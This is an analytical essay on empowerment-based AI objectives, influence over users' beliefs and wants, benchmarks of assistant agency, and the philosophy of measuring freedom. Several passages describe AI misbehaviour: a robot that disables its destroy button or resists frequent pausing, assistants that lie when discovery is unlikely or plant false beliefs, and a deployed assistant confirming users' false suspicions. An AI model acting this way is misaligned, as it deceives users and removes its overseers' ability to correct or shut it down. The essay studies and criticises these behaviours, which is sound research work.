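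The simplest remedy is to reward the assistant for *joint empowerment*, the sum of the user's and the bystander's. Yang and colleagues tried this on 110 further grids where each person had to fetch a key before reaching a goal. An assistant serving only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. Switching to joint empowerment raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. Across the 106 grids, bystanders earned more reward and users earned less (both $p < 0.001$).

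The user's loss may be acceptable. Most people would want a nurse's robot to take a slightly slower route if the faster one shut a patient in. But the experiment gave both people equal weight, and the researchers say there is no ground truth about whom to prioritise. The assistant also has to know which actions each bystander can take, which may be unrealistic in a busy corridor.

Another weakness of a plain sum is that it gives the same score to two people with 2 bits each as to one person with 4 bits and another with none.

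### Combining people's power

Heitzig and Potham designed a formula that distinguishes these cases. If $I_h(s)$ is the goal-attainment power of person $h$ in state $s$, in bits, then the power of everyone together is

$$P(s) = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}.$$

The parameter $\xi$ (xi) is positive and sets how strongly the formula favours people with little power. Suppose a user and a bystander each have 2 bits, enough to attain any of four goals reliably. A robot could move a box so that the user has 3 bits and the bystander 1. The sum is 4 bits either way. With $\xi = 1$, leaving the box alone gives

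$$P = -\log_2(2^{-2} + 2^{-2}) = 1,$$

and moving it gives

$$P = -\log_2(2^{-3} + 2^{-1}) \approx 0.68,$$

so the robot has a reason to leave the box where it is. At $\xi = 1$, each person adds 1 divided by their effective number of goals to the sum inside the logarithm. The user with eight goals adds 0.125 and the bystander with two adds 0.5, so the person with fewer goals matters more to the result.

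The formula follows from axioms that mostly match the ones for individual power, with people in place of goals. Joint power should depend only on how much power each person has, not on who they are, and adding an imaginary person with unlimited power should not change it. The result is again a sum, with one term per person.

The shape of the terms comes from two further axioms. The first is that delaying everyone's goals equally should not change any ranking. Because power is a logarithm, an equal delay lowers each person's power by the same number of bits, and only a few kinds of function preserve their rankings under such a change. The second is that moving some power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one should raise the total, as long as it does not reverse their order. These axioms leave only the terms in the formula. The outer logarithm makes one person's power in two unrelated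 games add up, as it did for individual power.

The transfer axiom is stronger than it may sound because its unit is the bit. Taking a bit from someone with 1,024 effective goals removes 512 of them, and giving a bit to someone with two goals adds two. The axiom counts this transfer as an improvement. Many people would agree if the two goals were food and shelter, but they might hesitate if neither person was badly off.

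### Protecting a person's last choice

The formula also limits how far gains for some people can make up for another's loss. Suppose eight people have 1 bit of power each, meaning a single choice between two reliable options, and let $\xi = 3$. Each person contributes $2^{-3}$, or one eighth, so the sum is 1. If the robot takes away one person's choice, that person alone contributes $2^0 = 1$. However much power the other seven gain, their contributions stay above zero, so the sum is more than 1 and joint power falls.

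In general, the gains of $k$ others who start with 1 bit each cannot offset one person's last bit if

$$k \le 2^{\xi} - 1.$$

The protection is stronger if the others start with more bits. If $\xi = 3$ and the others start with 3 bits each, even 448 of them could not make up for the loss.

The rule stops protecting a person's last choice once the group is large enough. When eight others start with 1 bit each, the robot may take away that choice if each of the eight ends up with more than 2 bits. With a million others, a gain of about three millionths of a bit each is enough. To prevent any gains to a million others from justifying the loss of one person's last bit, a designer would have to set $\xi$ to about 20. A person with 2 bits would then count for only a millionth as much as a person with 1 bit, and the robot would attend almost entirely to the least powerful.

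Heitzig and Potham admit that the inequality aversion in their objective might seem extreme, but defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights. However, a right normally holds regardless of how many people would benefit from violating it, while this protection depends on a parameter that the designer has to raise as the population grows.

### Time and chance

A robot's actions affect people's power later as well as now, and usually not with certainty. Heitzig and Potham first combine joint power over the moments of one possible future, and then over all the futures that might happen:

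$$T = -\log_2 \sum_{u \ge t} \gamma_r^{\,u-t}\, 2^{-\eta P(s_u)}, \qquad L(s_t) = -\log_2 \mathbb{E}\left[2^{-\rho T}\right].$$

$T$ is the score of one future from time $t$ onwards, and $L$ is the long-term power the robot tries to raise. $\gamma_r$ is the robot's discount factor. $\eta$ (eta) penalises power that varies over time, and $\rho$ (rho) penalises uncertainty.

The arithmetic for moments and possible futures works as it does for people. Without discounting and with $\eta = 1$, two moments with 2 bits each have a combined score of 1, while 3 bits followed by 1 bit scores 0.68. With $\rho = 1$, a future certain to score 2 is worth 2, while a coin toss between futures scoring 3 and 1 is worth 1.68.

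The axioms settle less about time and uncertainty. For time, they require that the ranking of two futures not depend on moments when the futures agree or on a beginning added to both, and that having more power earlier be better. Together with the axioms about delay and unrelated games, this leaves three families of formulas, which penalise unevenness over time, ignore it or favour it. Heitzig and Potham chose to penalise it. The axioms for uncertainty also allow penalising it, ignoring it or favouring it, and Heitzig and Potham again chose to penalise it. With $\rho = 1$, a program can calculate $L$ backwards from the final states, one step at a time.

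The formula combines people's power at each moment before combining the results over time, so the score doesn't depend on who has more power at any given moment. Suppose two people share a car, and whoever has it has 3 bits of power while the other has 1. The formula gives the same score whether they take turns or one of them keeps the car forever, though most people would think taking turns is fairer.

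Heitzig and Potham describe an alternative that first combines each person's power over their lifetime. With $\xi = 3$, $\eta = 1$ and two undiscounted moments, taking turns scores 1.03 under this alternative and the permanent arrangement scores −0.02. They preferred the original order mainly for practical reasons, one being that it gives a measure of everyone's power at the present moment.

A short future can also score higher than a long one, because every additional moment adds a positive term to the sum in $T$, which lowers the score. With $\eta = 1$, a future that ends immediately with $P = 0$ scores 0, while one that continues for 100 moments with $P = 1$ scores about −5 at $\gamma_r = 0.99$. If a designer modelled a catastrophe as the end of the game, the robot could therefore have a reason to cause it. To avoid this, the designer has to model the catastrophe as a state that continues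 indefinitely with people powerless, as the paper's examples do for the destruction of the robot.

The robot then chooses its actions with probabilities

$$\pi_r(a \mid s) \propto 2^{\beta_r Q_r(s,a)},$$

where $Q_r$ is the long-term power it expects after action $a$. This is *soft* maximisation. If $\beta_r = 5$, an action that gives people one more bit is 32 times as likely, but the robot does not always take the best one. The purpose is to avoid pushing an imperfect measure to its limit, the danger that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell identified. The price is that the robot sometimes takes bad actions on purpose. At $\beta_r = 5$, it takes an action that is two bits worse than the best about a thousandth as often as the best one. That may be tolerable for a robot fetching cups, but not for one that could start a fire.

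### What the robot would do in simple cases

Heitzig and Potham derived some of the robot's behaviour mathematically in very small models, including the best menu size discussed earlier. Another result concerns confirmation. A person wants the robot to do one of two tasks and gives the wrong order 10% of the time. The robot can act at once or only after the person has given the same order several times in a row. If the orders do not match, they start again. Each order takes one step, and the discount factor is 0.99.

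If the robot acts on the first order, the person's capability for the task they want is 0.891. Asking for one confirmation raises it to 0.964, because a mistake has to happen twice to do harm. Asking for a second confirmation lowers it slightly from there, to 0.958, because it adds delay and more chances for error. The robot therefore asks for confirmation once and then obeys.

The exact number depends on whether the formula discounts the first round of orders. The formula in their 2025 paper did not, so with the same error rate and discount, the robot asked back twice. Both calculations assume that the robot ignores the person's later power. A robot that counted it would have another reason to delay an irreversible action, since the person can change their mind until the robot acts.

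The robot also tends to announce how it will respond to people. Suppose it has two buttons, and the person wants either task A or task B. If the robot labels the buttons and commits itself to the labels, a careful person always gets the right task and has 1 bit of power. If it does A whatever the person presses, the person has 0 bits. If it responds to the buttons but leaves them unlabelled and keeps its plan secret, the person has to guess and has −1 bit at $\zeta = 2$, which is worse than being ignored.

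The general result covers one perfectly rational person and a robot that always takes the best action. Such a robot does at least as well by committing in advance to whatever it would have done anyway, because the person can then plan accordingly. The proof assumes the robot can convey its whole policy. Heitzig and Potham note that this is generally impossible for a complicated policy, so a real robot would have to decide what to disclose.

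### Pausing and destroying the robot

The results on switching the robot off are less reassuring. In the model, a running robot adds $d$ bits to one person's power. The robot can enable or disable a pause button, whose effect the person can undo, and a destroy button, whose effect is permanent. Each enabled button gives the person another bit of power, because they can choose whether to press it. The robot expects the person to pause it with probability $p$ at each step and destroy it with probability $q$.

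For most values of these numbers, the robot keeps the pause button and disables the destroy button, because a pause only interrupts its help to the person, while destruction ends it permanently. In an example where the robot raises the person's power from 90 to 100 bits, it keeps the pause button as long as $p$ is below about one in 11.

That threshold appears to be far too generous. The calculation raises the number of bits to a power, but the objective has the bits in the exponent. With the exponent restored and $\xi = \eta = 1$, the robot prefers having the pause button to having neither button only if

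$$p < \frac{1}{\gamma_r\,(2^d - 1)}.$$

This is about one in 1,000 for the 10 bits in the example, and about one in seven for a robot that adds 3 bits. The more useful the robot is, the less readily it lets the person pause it.

The correction also strengthens the result about the destroy button. At $\gamma_r = 0.99$, even a robot that adds nothing to the person's power would disable the button if it expected the person to press it more often than about once in 200 steps. This is because destroying the robot would take away the person's choice about whether to pause or destroy it, and the formula counts that choice as power.

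A working pause button may be enough for someone who wants to correct a robot, provided they can leave the robot paused. But people are most likely to press the button often when the robot is behaving badly, and frequent pausing gives this robot a reason to disable the button. Carey and Everitt's guarantee required a system that shuts down whenever the person asks, so an objective that makes obedience depend on the robot's own estimate of its usefulness cannot provide it.

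Heitzig and Potham say it is unclear whether these effects are undesirable, because they occur only when they increase people's power by the robot's measure. Their reply depends on the measure and the robot's world model being right, but people usually want to destroy a robot because they think something about it is wrong. As a partial remedy, the designer could have the robot assume a small chance at each step that it will stop working or become corrupted, which would give it a reason to keep people from depending on it. If they depended on it less, $d$ would be smaller and the robot would tolerate more pausing.

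### Predictions without proofs

The 2026 paper also offers several hypotheses about the robot's behavior, without formal analysis. The robot would follow social norms that help people attain their goals, such as driving on the side of the road that others expect. It would be reluctant to give people the means to harm themselves, and more reluctant to give them the means to harm others. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if those beliefs helped them attain their goals.

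An AI that maximizes $P$ would usually divide resources equally. If each unit of a resource adds one bit of power and $\xi = 1$, giving two people one unit each yields $P = 0$, while giving both units to one of them yields $P = −0.32$. An unequal division can score higher when something is much more useful whole than in parts. For example, if power is the square of a person's share of a single unit, giving the whole unit to one person scores higher than splitting it, though the formula does not determine which person should get it.

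The robot might also gain more power than the people it serves. If it does research for them and they can understand only some of its findings, it can use findings that they can't. Heitzig and Potham think it is debatable whether this is a problem if people's power rises too. The difference in power matters more if the robot can also disable its own destroy button.

Their 2025 paper works through small examples of several of these predictions. In one, a robot can give someone a pill that causes a permanent coma. If the person can otherwise attain 100 goals, the robot provides the pill only if the chance of their taking it is below about one in a million at each step. This protects someone in a passing crisis, but the robot would also refuse a terminally ill person who had firmly decided to spend their remaining time unconscious.

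The 2025 paper also includes the only experiment. In a small grid world, a person stood behind a locked door that only the robot could open. The robot did not know where the person wanted to go, and every open square counted as a possible goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way.

This is a sensible check of the individual measure, but it involved only one simulated person, so $P$ is $\xi I$ and the formula involves no comparison between people. No experiment has yet tested how the robot would divide power between people, or whether it would protect someone's last remaining choice. The 2026 paper has no experiments and calls for an independent attempt to find faults in the whole approach.

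### Who is counted, and who decides

The formula needs a list of people, and changes to the list can affect the joint power $P$ more than changes in anyone's individual power. Each person adds a positive term to the sum, so adding someone always lowers $P$. With $\xi = 1$, two people with 2 bits each have a joint power of 1. Adding a third person with 2 bits lowers it to 0.42, although nobody has lost any power.

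Removing people from the list raises $P$. If one person has 2 bits and another has none, $P$ is −0.32, and removing the person with none raises it to 2. A world model that removes the dead from the list would therefore reward the robot when the least powerful people die. Keeping the dead on the list with zero bits avoids this.

The same choice arises for people who do not exist yet, such as a child the couple is deciding whether to have. If the child joins the list at birth, $P$ falls, so the robot has a reason to discourage them. If the list already includes the possible child at zero bits, the birth raises $P$, so the robot has a reason to encourage them. Heitzig and Potham expect problems of this kind, and about who counts as human, when a system affects very large numbers of people, but the car example involves only a couple and a robot.

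The axiom that everyone counts equally, whoever they are, also means that the robot gives no priority to the person who bought it. A nurse's robot would help whichever patient or visitor it could empower most effectively, and might leave the nurse without help. This may suit a public service, but few people would buy a home assistant that behaved this way.

A designer can keep a special role for the user by making everyone's power a constraint instead of the goal. Heitzig and Potham sketch a version in which the robot helps its user, for example through an assistance game, but takes an action only if it expects long-term joint power to be at least as high as if today's level continued forever. This seems a better fit for a personal assistant, though it still allows one bystander to lose options if others gain enough.

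The law offers protection that does not depend on the agent's objective. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats an agent's effects on outsiders as an *externality*, which in economics means a harm to people who were not party to a decision. When an agent places an order for its user, it also affects the seller, the seller's rivals and perhaps workers' safety, though none of these people authorised it. The usual remedies are liability after the harm and regulation before it. Liability works only if someone can trace the harm to an actor, which requires a record of what the agent decided and did. Lost options are especially hard to trace because bystanders may never learn that they had them.

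Someone also has to set the full objective's seven parameters: two discount factors, the preference for reliability, the aversions to inequality, to unevenness over time and to uncertainty, and the strength of maximisation. The axioms restrict the ranges of these parameters but do not determine their values.

The choice of $\xi$ can decide who wins a conflict. Suppose a user and a bystander each have 2 bits of power, and the robot can raise the user to 4 bits by reducing the bystander to 1.5. This increases joint power if $\xi = 1$, so the robot does it, but decreases joint power if $\xi = 3$, so the robot doesn't. The break-even point is about 1.9. A user setting $\xi$ would have a reason to choose a lower value and the bystander would want a higher one, but the bystander is usually not there when someone sets up the robot.

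## Influence on what people believe and want

An assistant can determine which room its user goes to while leaving every door unlocked. It can say that the kitchen is on fire, or persuade the user not to want to go there. The user could still walk into the kitchen in both cases, so the number of reachable rooms does not change.

### Options that exist only in someone's mind

Suppose a person is in a room with a closed door and a lever. If the lever opens the door, the person can stay or leave, which is 1 bit of control. But a working lever is useless to someone who thinks it does nothing, so a designer might measure control by what the person *believes* their actions would do. An AI assistant can then raise this measure by telling the person that the lever opens the door, whether or not it does.

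| The lever | Capacity of the real room | Capacity as the person believes it to be | Goal-attainment power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works, and the person knows | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Works, but the person thinks it does nothing | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Does nothing, but the person thinks it works | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Does nothing, and the person knows | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The answers in the last column, where the two goals are staying and leaving, are the most sensible because they depend on what would really happen if the person acted on their beliefs. The assistant gains by telling the person about a lever that works, but not by inventing one.

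The robot must still rely on its own model of the room, and Heitzig and Potham warned in 2025 that faults in training could produce "convenient" but inaccurate world models. If the robot's model wrongly included a working lever, the robot would recommend the lever and count the extra bit.

One defence of measuring believed control is that the person will stop trusting the assistant once they pull the lever and nothing happens. The assistant can then no longer raise their score by telling them things, so over many interactions its best strategy may be to say things that the person can check and find true.

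How well this works depends on patience and on the chance of discovery. Suppose the lie adds 1 bit for one step, being trusted adds 0.1 bits at every later step, and the person discovers the lie with probability $d$. Lying pays if

$$1 > d \times 0.1 \times \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

At $\gamma = 0.9$, all future trust is worth only 0.9 bits, so the assistant scores higher by lying even if the person is certain to find out. At $\gamma = 0.99$, trust is worth 9.9 bits, and the assistant scores higher by lying only if $d$, the chance that the person finds out, is below about 10%. A patient assistant thus has good reason to be honest about a lever that the person is about to pull, but much less reason to be honest about a fire exit, which most people never try. Trust also depends on what people find believable, so an assistant protecting its reputation might not mention a fact that its user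 would reject.

### Expectations about other people

Goal-attainment power does not increase when people believe in a lever that doesn't exist, but it can increase when they hold the false beliefs about other people that Heitzig and Potham predicted. This risk arises where people would attain fewer of their goals if they predicted each other correctly.

Suppose a fallen tree blocks a road that two neighbours use. Moving it takes both of them, and each will come only if they expect the other to. Each correctly expects the other to stay at home, so the road stays blocked. If a robot tells each neighbour that the other has promised to come, both come and clear the road, and they really can reach more places than before.

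In that case, telling the lie makes it true, but other useful lies stay false. Suppose a village is draining its well, and the robot tells every household that the neighbours report anyone who takes too much. Nobody actually reports anyone, but people use less water and the well lasts the summer.

Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty on the divergence between what people believe about each other's behaviour and what the robot's model predicts. This also gives the robot a reason to share its predictions, since doing so can reduce the divergence. The penalty would apply to the lie about the well, though a large enough gain in power could outweigh it. It might not apply to the lie about the tree, because by the time the neighbours set out, each expects the other to come, and the robot predicts the same.

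The robot could have cleared the road honestly, by asking each neighbour whether they would come if the other did and passing on the answers. If both methods work equally well, the objective scores them the same. The neighbours gain power either way, but they might well object to the lie if they found out. Where several arrangements are possible, a robot that controls everyone's expectations also chooses which one they settle on.

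### Making someone hungrier for power

In his exchange with Cannell, Byrnes compared two things an AI might do on a Monday. It could gather resources and give them to a person on Tuesday to use for the rest of their life. Or it could brainwash the person into wanting more power, so that they gather more resources themselves from Tuesday onwards. Byrnes thought the first was good and the second bad, and did not see how an empowerment formula would treat them differently.

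Cannell replied that an AI more capable than people would almost by definition do better by generating the wealth directly. This is a reasonable answer for an AI that can run a business, but not for a chatbot, which can affect its user's wealth only by talking to them.

A capable AI could also do both. The earlier assistant, which maximises a person's savings in ten years' time at 5% interest, has a reason to make the person rich and a further reason to persuade them to stop spending. If the person spends $100 at the end of each year, persuading them to stop adds $1,258 to the final balance, however large a fortune the assistant hands over.

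How much an assistant gains by changing what someone wants depends on the measure of empowerment. In a given situation, channel capacity and goal-attainment power don't depend on what the person currently wants, so they neither reward nor penalise a change of wants in itself. Effective empowerment depends on what the person actually does, so it rewards some changes. In the four-button lift example, an assistant could raise the score from 0.63 bits to 2 bits without altering the lift, by making someone who nearly always chose one room restless enough to press every button equally often.

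### Which version of the person to satisfy

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* explains why a safeguard that requires the person to want the result sets no fixed standard once the AI can change what the person wants. The paper models a person as having a "cognitive state", which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change that state, so the person may score the same action differently afterwards.

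In the paper's main example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who does not want to see them. He scores the first one at −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then scores each later one at +100. If the AI maximises the total of the scores Bob gives at the time, influencing him produces a higher total than not influencing him from the third step on.

Judging everything by Bob's original wants would protect him, but only because he started out without the conspiracy theories. If he had started as a believer and later lost interest, an AI following the same rule would try to draw him back in. The rule can also make people miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet but dislikes the life once he becomes one. An AI that serves his original ambition will keep encouraging him to write.

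Judging by what the person ends up wanting is worse, because the AI can influence those wants. In the paper's example, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might instead ease her worries about her health so that she is happy eating fast food.

The paper compares eight standards of this kind and finds that each either encourages influence that people may object to or is too cautious to be practical. The most protective one lets the AI act only if every possible version of the person would rate the result at least as highly as if the AI had done nothing. It resembles non-obstruction, with versions of one person in place of different goals. In Bob's case, the only option that meets this standard is for the AI to do nothing.

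The same numbers can also describe influence that seems welcome, so a more precise calculation would not settle the matter. Suppose Bob hates his first piano lesson and scores it at −100, then comes to love playing and scores every later lesson at +100. Most people would call this education, but a formula that uses only the scores gives the same result for the piano lessons as for the conspiracy theories.

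### What deployed assistants do

Two recent projects measured this kind of influence in language-model assistants, one with invented users and one with real ones. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models on six behaviours they thought would support a user's agency. One language model wrote 500 user messages for each behaviour, and another scored the replies, deducting points for specific faults.

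| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Asking clarifying questions | Asks for help but leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |
| Maintaining social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | 33.0% |
| Encouraging learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 33.5% |
| Deferring important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision | 39.2% |
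| Correcting misinformation | Sends a paragraph with one false claim in it | 39.6% |
| Avoiding value manipulation | States an odd value that conflicts with, say, money | 42.1% |

The value-manipulation test is closest to Byrnes's worry. For example, a user might care strongly about palindromes and have to choose between a palindrome and more money. The model does well if it helps according to the user's values and badly if it steers them towards the money. Anthropic's models did best overall across the six behaviours but worst on this one, at 25.1%, compared with 56.2% for Meta's.

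"Manipulation" may be too strong a word for what this test detects, because a model could lose points for openly arguing that the money matters more, which Mill would have allowed. The researchers chose odd values partly to avoid setting off the models' safety filters, so the scores are weak evidence of how the models treat political or religious values.

In the test of important decisions, the user asks the model to decide and gives reasons, such as stress, for not wanting to do it themselves. A model that declines scores well, even though it doesn't give the user what they asked for. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that people disagree about what agency requires, and their own check supports this. When 468 people rated a sample of replies, the scoring model's ratings agreed moderately well with their average (0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement). A typical individual's ratings agreed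 much less with the average of the others (0.32).

The benchmark covers single replies in English from models that are now more than a year old. It doesn't measure whether the advice raises or lowers anyone's agency, since no real person receives it.

*Who's in Charge?*, a study led by Anthropic, used Claude models to classify 1.5 million real conversations that people had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. The models checked each conversation for the *potential* to distort the user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgements, or take over actions that ought to express the user's values.

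Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be about 76,000. Severe forms of the other two were rarer, but still above one in 10,000. When moderate cases are included, at least one of the three appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in less than 1% of those about software development.

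Claude mostly confirmed false suspicions that users already had, such as that relatives or intelligence services were following them, using words like "CONFIRMED". It seldom invented the false beliefs itself, so an objective that penalised an assistant only for introducing falsehoods would miss most of these cases.

The study also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations the user seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% they seemed to have acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. Both figures are probably too low, since people who regret a message may not come back to say so.

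In ratings from a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations, users gave fewer thumbs-up than average when they had acted against their values, but more than average when they had adopted false beliefs. Most of those who had adopted false beliefs showed no sign of regret. Users marked Claude down for the harm they noticed, so the threat of losing their trust would do little to discourage harm they didn't notice.

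In the same sample, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not say why, though the mix of people who leave ratings may have changed.

The exact rates deserve some caution. The classifier came within one severity level of a human rater more than 95% of the time, but there are only four levels, so it could rate a moderate case as severe and still be counted as agreeing. The study covers one company's assistant, one conversation at a time, and has no comparison with what the same people would have believed or done without the assistant.

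The study's definition also leaves out what people are able to do, so a prisoner who understands their situation and acts on their own values counts as empowered. Channel capacity measures people's options but not whether their beliefs are accurate, so it may not fall when a user comes to believe wrongly that spies are following them.

### What a better measure would include

A designer who wanted to count both kinds of loss could start with goal-attainment power, $I(s)$, and subtract two penalties:

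$$I(s) - \lambda\,D_{\text{belief}} - \mu\,D_{\text{want}}.$$

$D_{\text{belief}}$ is the distance between the person's beliefs and the best available evidence. To detect the lie about the fallen tree, it has to cover beliefs about whether the neighbour promised to come, as well as whether they will. $D_{\text{want}}$ is the distance between what the person wants now and what they would have wanted if the AI had been inactive, which is close to how *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* defines influence. The weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set how much each distance matters.

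The second penalty would discourage an assistant from making the lift user restless, but it would discourage the piano teacher just as much. Prohibiting all influence on how a person's wants develop left doing nothing as the only permitted policy in most of the paper's examples. A designer could exempt changes that the person agreed to beforehand, knowing how they would come about. Bob would then refuse the conspiracy theories and might accept the piano lessons. But the exemption would still allow changes that people later regret, as when Derek agrees to become a poet.

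Nobody can observe what a particular user would have wanted without the assistant. A randomised trial could estimate the assistant's average effect on a group, but large changes in opposite directions can cancel out in the average. The penalty also requires an estimate of what the person wants now, but Heitzig and Potham designed their robot to work without one.

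## Whether options can be counted without judging them

Heitzig and Potham designed their robot to work without knowing what a person wants, but it still needs a list of things the person might want. Other measures also need a list of some kind, because counting options requires deciding which differences make two options distinct.

Suppose a person is ill and a robot has time for one errand. It can buy paint in eight shades, which lets the person choose a bedroom colour, or collect a medicine, which lets the person choose whether to be cured. The eight shades provide 3 bits of goal-attainment power and the medicine provides 1 bit, so a robot that maximises this power buys the paint.

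This result depends on how finely the list divides colours. If all eight shades are kinds of white and the list contains only "white", the paint provides 0 bits.

A defender of the measure could reply that a robot looking further ahead would count the outings, work and travel that a cure makes possible. This is a good reply for many illnesses, but it doesn't cover a medicine that stops pain without letting the person do anything new. The robot also still has to list journeys and jobs as finely as it lists shades.

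Dividing one thing into several can also destroy an option. Suppose the person has a whole apple but no knife, and the robot could cut the apple into eighths. Cutting it would give the person more things to pick up, but they would no longer have the option of a whole apple. The table shows the person's channel capacity, in bits, under four descriptions of the outcome.

| What the description records | Apple left whole | Apple cut into eighths |
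|---|---|---|
| Which eighths the person takes | 1 | 8 |
| How many eighths the person takes | 1 | 3.17 |
| Whether the person takes any apple | 1 | 1 |
| Whether the person has a whole apple | 1 | 0 |

In the first row, the person can take or leave each of eight apple pieces, which makes 256 possible outcomes. The apple and the person are the same in every row. Cutting the apple helps someone who wants to share it and hinders someone who wants to bake it whole, so a designer who picks a row is also guessing what people want to do with apples.

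### Ranking menus by number alone

Welfare economists have studied a similar problem: when does one menu of options offer a person more freedom than another? Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proved that three axioms allow only one answer:

1. All menus with a single option offer the same freedom.
2. A menu of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
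3. Adding the same new option to two menus, or removing the same option from both, does not change how they rank.

For someone getting to work, the first axiom implies that having only a bus offers as much freedom as having only a train. By the third, this is still true after adding a car to both, so a bus and a car offer as much freedom as a train and a car. Swapping one option at a time in this way turns any menu into any other of the same size, so all menus of the same size offer equal freedom. By the second axiom, a bus and a car offer more freedom than a bus alone, and by the third this is still true after adding the same further options to both. Each extra option therefore increases freedom, and the ranking depends only on the number of options. Pattanaik and Xu called this a "naive principle".

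Together, the axioms leave out how similar the options are, although each axiom looks harmless on its own. Under them, cream paint alone offers as much freedom as navy alone, so white and cream must offer as much as white and navy. Most people would say that white and cream offer hardly any choice.

Foster traces the result mainly to the first axiom. Even if the second is weakened to say that an extra option never reduces freedom, and the third is limited to adding options, the only rankings allowed are those that count options up to some cap and ignore any beyond it. Foster considers the first axiom reasonable if the options are indistinguishable, but thinks anyone who knows a person's preferences would need a reason to ignore those preferences.

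The economist Amartya Sen objected to counting options for a similar reason. In an example based on his work, one menu has three options that are "great", "terrific" and "wonderful", and another has three that are "bad", "awful" and "dismal". Counting ranks the two menus equally, and adding a fourth terrible option to the second menu would rank it above the first.

A designer who chose the measure because a higher score was supposed to be good for the person can't defend it by saying that someone with three dreadful options is as free as someone with three excellent ones, only worse off.

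### Weighting options by preference or variety

One fix is to consider only the preferences that a reasonable person might have, as Pattanaik and Xu did in later work. In Foster's version, one menu offers at least as much freedom as another if its best option is at least as good as the other menu's best option under every one of these preferences. Foster gives the example of a film fan who sometimes wants dancing and sometimes wants fights. A menu of two films, one with the most dancing and the other with the most fighting, offers more freedom than a menu of two films in between, although no single film is better in both moods.

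A designer could rank one menu of options above another when some reasonable preferences favour it and none favour the other. A menu with one excellent option then beats a menu with three dreadful ones, if every reasonable preference favours the excellent option. But this rule leaves many menus unranked, and the more preferences the designer allows, the fewer menus can be compared. If the designer allows every possible preference, one menu beats another only when it contains all the other's options and more.

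Arrow's method ranks the remaining menus by giving each preference a probability. An option's value under a given preference could be the number of Sen's six options, including itself, that it equals or beats. A menu's score would then be the value of its best option under each preference, averaged using those probabilities.

| Menu | All rankings equally likely | Only rankings with excellent above dreadful |
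|---|---|---|
| One dreadful option | 3.5 | 2 |
| Three dreadful options | 5.25 | 3 |
| One excellent option | 3.5 | 5 |
| Three excellent options | 5.25 | 6 |

When all preference rankings are equally likely, only the number of options matters, as Foster points out for the general case. A designer who claims to know nothing about people's preferences, and so treats all rankings as equally likely, is assuming that people are as likely to prefer a dismal option to a wonderful one as the reverse.

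Restricting the list to reasonable preferences fixes this, but someone has to decide which preferences are reasonable. This is easy for "dismal" and "wonderful", but harder when a person cares strongly about palindromes, as one of the simulated users in *HumanAgencyBench* does. A designer who finds that preference unreasonable would give no weight to the options the person cares about most.

Another repair is to measure the variety of the options. Nehring and Puppe, in *Diversity*, describe a method that Pattanaik and Xu proposed in 2000. It sorts options into as few groups as possible, so that all the members of a group are similar to each other, and then counts the groups. If the eight shades are arranged from light to dark and only neighbouring shades are similar, they form four groups. If shades two steps apart are also similar, they form three, and if all the shades are similar, they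 form one. The result depends on how close two shades must be to be considered similar.

Nehring and Puppe (2002), in *A Theory of Diversity*, instead add up the values of all the attributes that at least one member of a set has:

$$v(S) = \sum_{A\,:\,A \cap S \neq \emptyset} \lambda_A.$$

Here $S$ is the set, $A$ is the group of things that share some attribute, and $\lambda_A$ is the weight of that attribute. Each attribute counts once, however many members of $S$ have it, so a second shade of white adds little to a set that already contains one.

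They illustrate the method with whales, rhinoceroses and sharks. Suppose "mammal" and "fish" have a weight of 2 each, and being a particular species has a weight of 1. A whale and a rhinoceros score 4, and a whale and a shark score 6. If "lives in the ocean" and "lives on land" are added with a weight of 3 each, the first pair scores 10 and the second scores 9. Which pair is more varied depends on how much habitat matters compared with ancestry.

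This method can favour the medicine over the paint, but only if the designer gives health a large weight. The designer may also have many weights to set, because eight options have up to 255 possible attributes, one for each group of options that might have something in common. The designer therefore has to rule most of these attributes out in advance.

Nehring and Puppe also criticise entropy as a measure of variety. Entropy treats any two things as either identical or completely different, so the result depends on a somewhat arbitrary division into types. Channel capacity and the other entropy-based measures of a person's options have the same weakness.

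### Traffic lights and religion

The philosopher Charles Taylor argued in 1979 that nobody can compare amounts of freedom without judging which freedoms are significant. He compared London with Albania, whose communist government had banned religion. Albania had few traffic lights, whereas Londoners had to stop at them every day. Since only a minority of Londoners worshipped in public, someone who just counted restricted actions might conclude that Albanians were freer. Taylor thought this was absurd, because religion matters far more to people than an uninterrupted drive.

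Ian Carter argued in *A Measure of Freedom* (1999) that freedom can be measured without judging the value of each option. He thought freedom has some value beyond that of the particular things people are free to do, partly because nobody knows which of those things will matter. A measure that weighted each action by its importance would miss this extra value, because it would only add up the values of particular freedoms. Carter proposed measuring the physical extent of the actions available to a person and which of those actions the person could combine.

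Measuring options by physical extent provides a fixed unit, so nobody can raise the score by listing more shades of white as separate options. It might even support Taylor's verdict on Albania, because a ban on religion prevents people from gathering, building, teaching and publishing throughout their lives, while a traffic light delays a journey by a minute. But this agreement is partly luck, since casting a vote takes very little space or time and most people consider it significant. *Ian Carter's non-evaluative theory of freedom and diversity* also questions whether a theory without values can account for the variety of a person's options.

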